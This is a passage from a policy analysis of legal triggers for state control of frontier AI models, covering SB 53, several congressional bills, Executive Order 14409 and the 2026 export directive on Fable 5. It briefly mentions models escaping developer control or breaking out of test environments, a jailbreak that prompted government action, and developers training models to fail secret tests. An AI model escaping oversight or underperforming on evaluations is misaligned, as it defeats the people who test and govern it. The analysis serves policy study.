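Training operations and test scores are proxies for danger. A legislature can instead name the harm it wants to prevent. California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

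An expected-harm trigger avoids the main faults of the other criteria. Better algorithms cannot make it obsolete, as they can a compute threshold, and it does not lose its usefulness over time, as a benchmark does. It is highly congruent in Diver's terms, because its wording describes what legislators fear. But officials have to predict the harm, and if they act in time, it never occurs and nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

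### What "more than 50 deaths" leaves open

The figures fix how large the harm must be, but SB 53's only standard for how probable it must be is "foreseeable and material". One model might have a 1 percent chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one that kills a million. Both incidents would exceed 50 deaths. An official who thought 1 in 10,000 too remote to be "material" would worry only about the first model, although its expected toll is 0.6 deaths a year and the second's is 100.

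The definition also sets no date by which the harm must be likely, and it is vague about how much the model must contribute to it. If a group of attackers has a 2 percent chance of success without AI and a 3 percent chance with a certain model, the model accounts for a third of the danger. Whether a third is "material" is a matter of opinion. If five rival models would help the attackers just as much, blocking only one of the six would not lower the attackers' chance of success. Each of the six developers could truthfully make that argument, and officials who accepted it each time would leave all six models on the market.

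The words "single incident" are more exact, but they can exclude large losses spread over many smaller incidents. If criminals used one model in 200 separate attacks on hospitals, each causing $10 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would approach $1 billion. California's definition would not cover these attacks. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 might have covered them because its definition of catastrophic risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, did not require a single incident.

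TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocks a bill with the same figures because it apparently tolerates $999 million of damage and 49 deaths. Every numerical threshold has cases just below it. They matter less here than for a speed limit, since nobody can forecast the damage from a cyberattack even to the nearest hundred million dollars.

These gaps are tolerable in SB 53 because crossing its line of harm does not let the state stop a model. The definition mainly determines which risks developers must assess and write about. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited the release or use of models that pose an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to the *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Under such a prohibition, a dispute between a developer and an official about the probability of harm would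 also be a dispute about whether the company could sell its product.

### Likelihood times severity

The usual way to fill the gap is to define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and set a limit on the product:

R = p × s

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examined such limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might, for example, prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

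Suppose, for example, that a law forbids any model that adds more than three expected deaths a year from biological attacks. Two analysts study the same model, and both assume that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people.

| Estimate | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that would try in a year | 20 | 10 |
| Share of them that get past the model's safeguards | 10% | 5% |
| Added chance that such a group succeeds | 0.4% | 0.2% |
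| Added chance of an attack in a year | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Added expected deaths in a year | 8 | 1 |

The analysts differ by only a factor of two on each of the first three lines, which is close agreement for such questions. But these differences multiply to a factor of eight, so one estimate puts the model well above the limit and the other puts it well below.

Experience would hardly help to decide between them. Someone who initially thought A and B equally likely to be right should still give A a 48 percent chance after ten years without an attack (0.992^10 against 0.999^10). The number in the statute would therefore do very little to bind the state, because a minister could cite A to block the model or B to leave it alone without lying, and no court could show that the minister had misapplied the limit.

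An incident that has already happened is much easier to prove than an expected one, but a law that applies only after deaths or damage applies too late. The June draft partly addressed this problem. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of a "critical safety incident", unlike those in the state laws, did not require actual harm. A model breaking out of its test environment could qualify even if nobody was hurt. Logs can show whether a model broke out, so near misses would be a more checkable trigger than forecasts. However, this trigger would not cover a model that caused a catastrophe without any warning.

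### Weighing the benefits

The FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk came from the House of Representatives' June draft, the *Great American AI Act* (2026). In that draft, the test took into account the "probability and magnitude" of both.

An economist would recommend weighing expected harm against benefits, but this test can justify very large risks. If a model brings society $200 billion in benefits and carries a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. That disaster would be 10,000 times the size of the $1 billion one in SB 53. The test would also allow the most risk for the most useful models, and their developers, who know most about the benefits, have a strong incentive to overestimate them.

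### Anthropic's draft as a procedure

Another way to deal with uncertain forecasts is to specify who must be convinced and in what order. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under it, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The procedure runs as follows:

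1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk tells Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it petitions the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and makes its own case there.
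4. A judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and considers the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. If the judge agrees with Commerce, the court suspends the model.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. If a model could help a group make a pathogen but the group would need a year of laboratory work, a judge might find that the resulting deaths are not imminent on the day of release. But if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, a judge could reasonably call the risk imminent, because nobody can recall the copies and release day is the last chance to prevent the deaths.

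Requiring the evaluator, Commerce and the judge all to agree makes them much less likely to stop a harmless model but more likely to miss a dangerous one. Suppose each recognizes a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and mistakes a harmless one for dangerous 20 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If all three must agree, they stop 51 percent of dangerous models (0.8^3) and less than 1 percent of harmless ones (0.2^3). If any one of them could stop a model alone, they would miss less than 1 percent of dangerous models but block 49 percent of harmless ones. Real mistakes would overlap, since all three would look at much the same evidence, and Commerce might petition without a warning from an evaluator, but the arrangement still strongly favors the developer.

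Anthropic's draft bill also restrains the government in a way that few other proposals do. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. That would stop officials from using other powers, such as export controls, to avoid a carefully drafted trigger. Anthropic had reason to care about this, because export restrictions cut off its access to two of its own models for over two weeks in June.

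In Anthropic's short public case for the bill, a spokesperson told reporters that it contained "sensible policies" and followed a framework that the company had promoted since June. That framework supported a government power to block dangerous deployments, as the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* indicates. A stronger argument for the draft is that a binding trigger needs an outsider who can say that officials have broken their own condition, and a judge who owes them no deference can do that.

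Critics thought the bill protected the company at the public's expense. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and collected the main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
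- The court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but the bill does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, made this point and said the draft made him "viscerally angry".
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that an order against a developer would probably be harder to get than it is under existing law.
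- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Bullock's objection is hard to answer. A ban on payment by result does not stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable evaluator the next year. The 72 hours for reporting also start only when the assessment ends, so an evaluator who would rather not report can keep testing. Calvin's point about the court is weaker than it first appears, because a petition to block a model is bound to be about the harm it might do. In a close case, a judge would still have an explicit instruction to weigh only one side.

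The draft also allows Commerce to ask the court for an order but doesn't require it to, so a government that preferred to ignore a dangerous model could choose never to file a petition. Hashim does credit the bill with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

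### Who has to wait: FRONTIER and MONITOR

When a model's danger is disputed, Anthropic's draft lets the model stay in use until a judge rules, so the public bears the burden of the delay. The July version of the FRONTIER Act put that burden on the developer. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that version with four cosponsors seven weeks after the discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

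*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the official summary from Rep. Trahan's office, describes an order that the Commerce Secretary could issue on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then request a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and afterward take the case to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

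Under both versions, the government must prove its case. But if the hearing took 30 days, a harmless model would be off the market during that time under FRONTIER, while a dangerous one would stay in use under Anthropic's draft. A month's lost sales would be large but have a known upper limit. The damage from a dangerous model has no such limit, which favors acting first and reviewing the order quickly.

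The July bill also made this order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". That rules out fewer restrictions than Anthropic's wording would. The limit would not apply to an official who cited trade policy or military procurement instead, so a developer would have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

Trahan's revised version, published in December without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor, is the least prescriptive of the three main bills that Hashim and colleagues compare. It contains no binding federal safety standards but still lets the government block dangerous models. Unlike the July text, it leaves stronger state laws in force.

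Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approves it. The government could therefore block a release by withholding approval, without having to find that the model is dangerous. The prohibition is clear, because whether a company has a license is a matter of record. The uncertainty lies in the test for granting a license and in how long an application may take.

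A licensing law such as MONITOR guards against hesitant officials better than FRONTIER does, because a dangerous model stays off the market if they do nothing. Under FRONTIER, it would stay on the market. Licensing is worse for the developer, which cannot tell a refusal from a delay and may have no decision to challenge in court. It would help to set a deadline for the government to approve the model or give reasons for not doing so, and legislators could write that deadline as a rule even if they could not define danger.

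### The SAFE AI Act's several triggers

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. It would also create an emergency power, which Rep. Sara Jacobs describes in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as "targeted" authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger".

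Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, it would drop to about a fifteenth in that time (6^1.5 ≈ 14.7). During those months, one of the vaguest conditions in the bill would apply without most of the measures meant to supply evidence for it.

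Emergency powers could also overlap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If Congress passed both bills, two departments could stop the same model on differently worded grounds, and a developer that had satisfied one department might still face action from the other.

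SAFE's most original provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require each developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities may grow, or on what goes into building them. CAISI could also require specific levels of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

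A bound on growth is unusual because the statute does not set the number, but the developer still learns it in advance. Congress writes a standard, and CAISI and the company turn it into a rule before the next training run. After that, it is far easier to determine whether the company exceeded its own figure than whether its model is dangerous.

The figure would still need careful wording. Anthropic released three Claude Sonnet models about four months apart, and they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Kaplan's index. Under a limit of five points every four months, the last model's seven-point rise would have been too large. Averaged over the eight months, however, the total rise of ten points would have been exactly at the limit.

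Bounds on inputs are more predictable, since a developer can control how much compute it buys but not how much a model will learn. They are also more likely to miss gains in capability. A company that only doubled its compute in a year could, with algorithms six times as efficient, do what would have taken twelve times its original compute a year earlier.

### Who should fill in the vague words

Senate leaders have been negotiating another bill but have not published any text. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have.

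"Duty of care" and "unsafe" are pure standards, and the groups that want strong regulation mostly accept such terms as long as the state interprets them. In September 2026, twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The organizations argued in their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that companies had repeatedly shown they could not write their own rules.

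Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic had the opposite fear, that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic in particular. Both fears have some basis in the events of 2026, and the disagreement over precision is partly about whether companies or officials are more likely to abuse vague wording. The two fears call for different drafting. People who distrust companies want officials to be able to raise the requirements quickly, while a company that distrusts officials wants fixed numbers and review by a judge.

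### Superintelligence as the condition

Two proposals have triggers based on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Energy Department run an evaluation program for advanced AI and prepare options for government oversight in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. Those options include possible nationalization, the top of the escalation ladder, which none of the other bills mentions. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

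The phrase "seems likely" gives neither a probability nor a date, and it applies to the arrival of something that does not yet exist. The vagueness does limited damage because the result would only be a set of proposals, and Congress would still have to pass a law before anyone took over a company. If that law copied the phrase, officials could meet the condition by citing almost any optimistic forecast from the industry.

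Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported the announcement in early September. Developers who ignored the ban could go to prison for 20 years, according to TechSpot. A criminal penalty makes the definition of superintelligence matter far more, because a jury would have to be sure that the defendant had broken the law, and courts expect criminal statutes to be clearer than most others.

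That definition is difficult to write. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill describes a system that works on its own for long periods toward broad goals, matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and might be able to alter itself in ways that escape human control. A model that beats the average adult at 95 tasks out of 100 but the best specialist at only 40 would meet the "most cognitive tasks" condition if "people" means average adults, but not if it means the best specialists. A developer would also learn the score only after training, when it might already have committed the crime. A cautious company would stop well short of the threshold, and supporters of a ban would probably consider that a success.

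### The triggers in order of precision

The ranking below is based on how far someone outside the government could check the finding, and it does not follow the severity of the consequences. SB 53, which mostly requires paperwork, is worded more precisely than several of the powers to block a model, and the only mention of nationalization has the vaguest condition.

| Law or proposal | What someone must find | Who decides | What follows |
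|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, growth bounds | The developer exceeded a bound set beforehand | CAISI | Civil penalties |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | A federal judge, after Commerce proves its case | A court order suspending the model |
| SB 53 | Foreseeable and material risk of harm on the same scale | Mainly the developer | Duties to assess and disclose |
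| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, who must justify the order at a hearing if challenged | Restriction of the model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence | A criminal court | Up to 20 years in prison |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | "Serious and immediate danger" | The Commerce Secretary | An order to halt |
| SAFE AI Act, release power | Unacceptable danger | The Commerce Secretary | No release |
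| Senate negotiators' plan | An unsafe model | The government, subject to challenge in court | No release |
| MONITOR Act | That the model merits approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | No release until approval |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | That superintelligence seems likely | The Energy Department | Options for Congress, including nationalization |

MONITOR's position could change the most. The bill would move close to the top if its regulator published numerical conditions for approval and had to license every model that met them.

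## Secret and undefined thresholds: US practice since June 2026

None of those bills is law. Meanwhile, the executive branch has been reviewing, restricting and clearing individual models. The closest it has to a working capability trigger is section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had reached a new level of hacking ability. Section 3 ties a government review to a measured capability, but officials keep both the measurement and the cut-off secret.

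### The trigger in section 3

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme with these parts:

- **Benchmark.** Officials must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
- **Threshold.** They must determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
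- **Decision-maker.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency within the Defense Department, makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials.
- **Consequence.** A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
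- **Disclaimer.** Nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model.

The phrase "such a determination" can be read in two ways. It follows an instruction to determine the threshold, so it may mean only that the director sets the threshold, in which case the order does not say who decides whether a particular model exceeds it. On a broader reading, the director makes both decisions. Under either reading, the director must consult the other officials but does not need their agreement.

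The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Section 3 sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last and provides for no further step if the reviewers dislike what they find. On the escalation ladder, Section 3 is only a testing measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even the testing could fall short if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the reviewers need more time.

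The disclaimer is the administration's formal position that it does not license models. But the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorizes. Officials can still restrict a model under another law, and section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not use the order to sue the NSA for misapplying its own threshold.

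### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government took a much stronger step using a different tool, an export restriction. It directed Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals to Fable 5, the company's newest public model, and Mythos 5, a more capable related model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, which gave the export restriction the same effect as an order to withdraw them.

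The government made this decision without a stated threshold. The NSA's benchmark was not due until August, and the letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every model is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

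That account comes from an interested party, and the government has not published its own. Officials may reasonably have thought that a jailbreak matters more in a stronger model. But if the only condition was that somebody had found a narrow jailbreak, every leading model met it, and something else must explain why the government acted against one company.

The section 3 benchmark would not have settled the matter even if it had been ready, because it measures what a model can do, and the June directive was apparently based on a weakness in the safeguards around the model. A government that might act on either capabilities or weak safeguards would need a separate trigger and test for each.

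The legal basis is also partly guesswork. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for any activity that the department finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to companies that export chips to China, but never one this broad.

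Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The restriction therefore ended through bargaining rather than under a published condition. A developer planning for state control needs to know what will end it as well as what will start it, but drafters of triggers tend to think mainly about the start.

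### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On June 26, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group. Its announcement said that the government had requested the limited release and that OpenAI had told the government who was in the group. The chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further, describing the recipients as entities that the federal government had vetted. Vetting would give the government more control than being told the names, because it could reject recipients.

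At about the same time, the government let some "trusted" domestic organizations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls altogether, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. No public criteria determined which organizations counted as trusted.

On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. OpenAI had waited 13 days in the stage between release to trusted partners and release to the public, for which section 3 sets no time limit. Neither the request nor the green light referred to a stated threshold.

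Google's experience was closer to what the order describes. The company said on July 21 that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Again, outsiders could not tell whether the model had met a condition or Google had simply offered it.

### Rules that companies could read but not copy

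The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified and that officials share it only "as appropriate". The framework itself is not classified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

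On August 4 the White House showed the document to a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), they could not scan or photograph it, so they largely had to rely on memory. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the group would not volunteer for a review without knowing its terms.

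Under the framework's main definition, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, according to people briefed on the meetings who spoke to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

"Closed-source" is the only one of these conditions that works as a precise rule, since anyone can check whether a developer has published a model's weights. It is also badly under-inclusive, because early review is most useful for open models, whose weights nobody can recall after release. The framework leaves out models such as the Chinese Kimi K3 and Qwen, whose developers have little reason to seek what a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the US government's "good graces".

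"State-of-the-art" makes coverage depend on what rivals have done, as a relative compute threshold does, so a dangerous model could escape review only because a competitor had built a more capable one. "National security risk", by contrast, could cover almost anything. The order's benchmark concerns only hacking, but the framework's phrase could easily include help with biological weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's secret threshold gives the phrase an exact meaning or whether officials use the phrase to go beyond the threshold.

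During a review, the developer has to keep the model in a secure environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Several officials from across the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Section 3 lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is covered, which should make the trigger more predictable. But if the answer comes only when the model is almost finished, the developer will already have spent most of the money.

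### The September accord

On September 29 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and an internal team verifies that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

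The accord has no trigger. Its four layers apply to "frontier" models regardless of what they can do, and no auditor's finding leads to state action. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, the auditors' reports could supply evidence for a trigger, and it would then matter who chooses and pays the auditors.

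The same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the president signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage and asked Congress to write the new term into law. This could cause trouble for the bills that use superintelligence as a condition. If federal law called every chatbot a super intelligence, the word would no longer distinguish the systems that worry the sponsors from the rest, and a ban on developing superintelligence or a plan for its arrival would depend entirely on the bill's own definition.

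### An exact line that nobody can see

The NSA's threshold may be precise. If the director fixed a number in August and has applied it unchanged since, the threshold is a rule by Kaplow's definition, because its content was settled before developers acted. To anyone who doesn't know the number, it looks like a standard. If Montana had given its patrol officers a maximum speed and forbidden them to reveal it, Stanko's ticket might have been correct, but Stanko could not have known whether the officer had applied the limit or guessed.

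Some of the secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the test tasks could train a model to fail them, or stop work just short of the cut-off. Published tasks also end up in training data, which was OpenAI's worry about ExploitBench. Foreign governments might learn from a detailed test of hacking ability which attacks the NSA fears most. But these reasons apply much more strongly to some parts of the trigger than to others.

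| Part | Reason to keep it secret | What outsiders could check if it were public |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers could train on them, and adversaries could learn from them | Whether the test resembles real attacks |
| Cut-off | Developers could aim just below it | Whether officials moved it |
| Each model's score | It might show thieves which model to steal | Whether officials treated similar models alike |
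| List of covered models | Weak, once a model is on sale | Whether officials use the trigger at all |
| Name of the decision-maker and date | Weak | Who has to answer for the decision |

The scores would be especially useful for revealing inconsistent decisions. If officials reported that a model scoring 62 was covered and that another, tested the same month, scored 70 and was not, anyone could see that they had not applied a single cut-off, even without knowing the cut-off or any of the tasks. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, saying that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable. Without a common measure, nobody outside the government could judge whether the comparison was fair.

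A secret threshold hides government inaction better than it hides overreach. A company whose model the government restricts will know and can complain in public, as Anthropic did. But if the NSA found that a model had crossed the threshold and officials did nothing, perhaps because a Chinese rival was close behind, people outside the government might never learn of the finding. A secret trigger is therefore of little use to people who want one to force a reluctant government to act.

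A secret threshold is also easy to change. The order directs officials to "maintain" the benchmark, and they will have to update it because models have quickly overtaken other tests. When a legislature or agency changes a published number to catch or spare one company, others can see the change and object, but the NSA could change the secret benchmark for the same purpose without anyone noticing. Giving the congressional intelligence committees a dated copy of each version would be a partial remedy, since their members can see classified material. The public would still have to trust those members, but the executive would no longer hold the only record.

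Large developers will gradually learn where a secret threshold lies. If a benchmark ran from 0 to 100 and officials told companies their results, a developer whose models scored 40, 55 and 70, with only the last covered, would know that the cut-off was above 55 and no higher than 70, while a newcomer would have no such information. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a similar complaint about the framework, which open-source developers had little chance to see. By September a coalition from both left and right was asking the White House to publish it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2026) that the rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it.

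### Who checks the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu takes the broader reading of section 3, under which the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch mistakes. Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for "trusted partners", so nobody can assess whether a company deserves early access.

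Liu first proposes using federally funded research and development centers, independent bodies that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu's second proposal is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organization does.

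The first proposal would probably make the findings more accurate, because a second group of experts could notice a badly designed task or a misplaced cut-off. It would do less to make the trigger binding. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centers have good reason to be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but less reason to accuse their own sponsor of bending a rule, and the public would not see their reports on a classified test.

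Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would help outsiders more. A water company that met the criteria but did not get access could cite them when asking why. There is also little reason to keep them secret, since listing the kinds of organization that need early warning of software flaws does not reveal how to exploit those flaws.

### Licensing without a license

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government already licenses frontier models in practice. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the administration sets the standards that models must meet and decides who gets them early and when companies may release them. Conner also argues that after the export controls on Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. In October, Conner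 (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

Conner's examples of possible abuse depend on secrecy. An administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while clearing the model of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened, and accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner proposes a statute that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

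Some people on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026) recalls a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary program would really be an involuntary approval system. The prediction deserves more weight than a description applied afterward because it came before the directive to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI. Thierer of the R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules.

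The evidence for de facto licensing is still limited, consisting mainly of one directive, one request that a company followed and one press report of an approval. OpenAI may have complied because it feared export controls, wanted good relations with a large customer, or expected a two-week delay to do it little harm. No developer is known to have refused a request, and a refusal would show much more clearly whether the scheme is voluntary.

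The events of June and July show what officials did without a secret threshold, which was not due until August, so they also cannot show that such a threshold fails to restrain officials. Because of secrecy, there has been no public count since then of the models that the NSA has found to be covered, so nobody outside the government can tell whether officials have followed their threshold, ignored it or never used it.

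Another possible explanation for the June letter is that the government was hostile to Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February, when the department designated it a "supply chain risk", and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling it out. The milder restriction on OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this, since it suggests a wider worry about hacking ability. If the June letter had stated a condition, people could have checked whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's models met it.

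Publishing the NSA's number would not have prevented the June directive, because Commerce acted under a separate law that the order left untouched. Commerce could have sent the same letter about a model well below the threshold. Officials got some of their freedom from vague wording, but at least as much from their power under this separate law, which did not depend on the trigger.

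## How much vagueness US courts allow

Commerce could restrict Fable 5 without a stated threshold, outside lawyers infer, because Congress had already given it broad power over exports. A law that let officials block models or run AI companies could be just as loosely worded unless US courts required more precision. Several separate doctrines determine how much they would require. Two sample triggers show how these doctrines differ. One lets the government act against a developer that trains a model "above 10^26 operations", and the other lets it act if a model "poses an unacceptable danger to national security".

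### Seizing the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The company presidents became operating managers for the United States, under Sawyer's direction. Existing management still handled ordinary business, and the companies could still pay dividends. The seizure was operational control without ownership on the escalation ladder.

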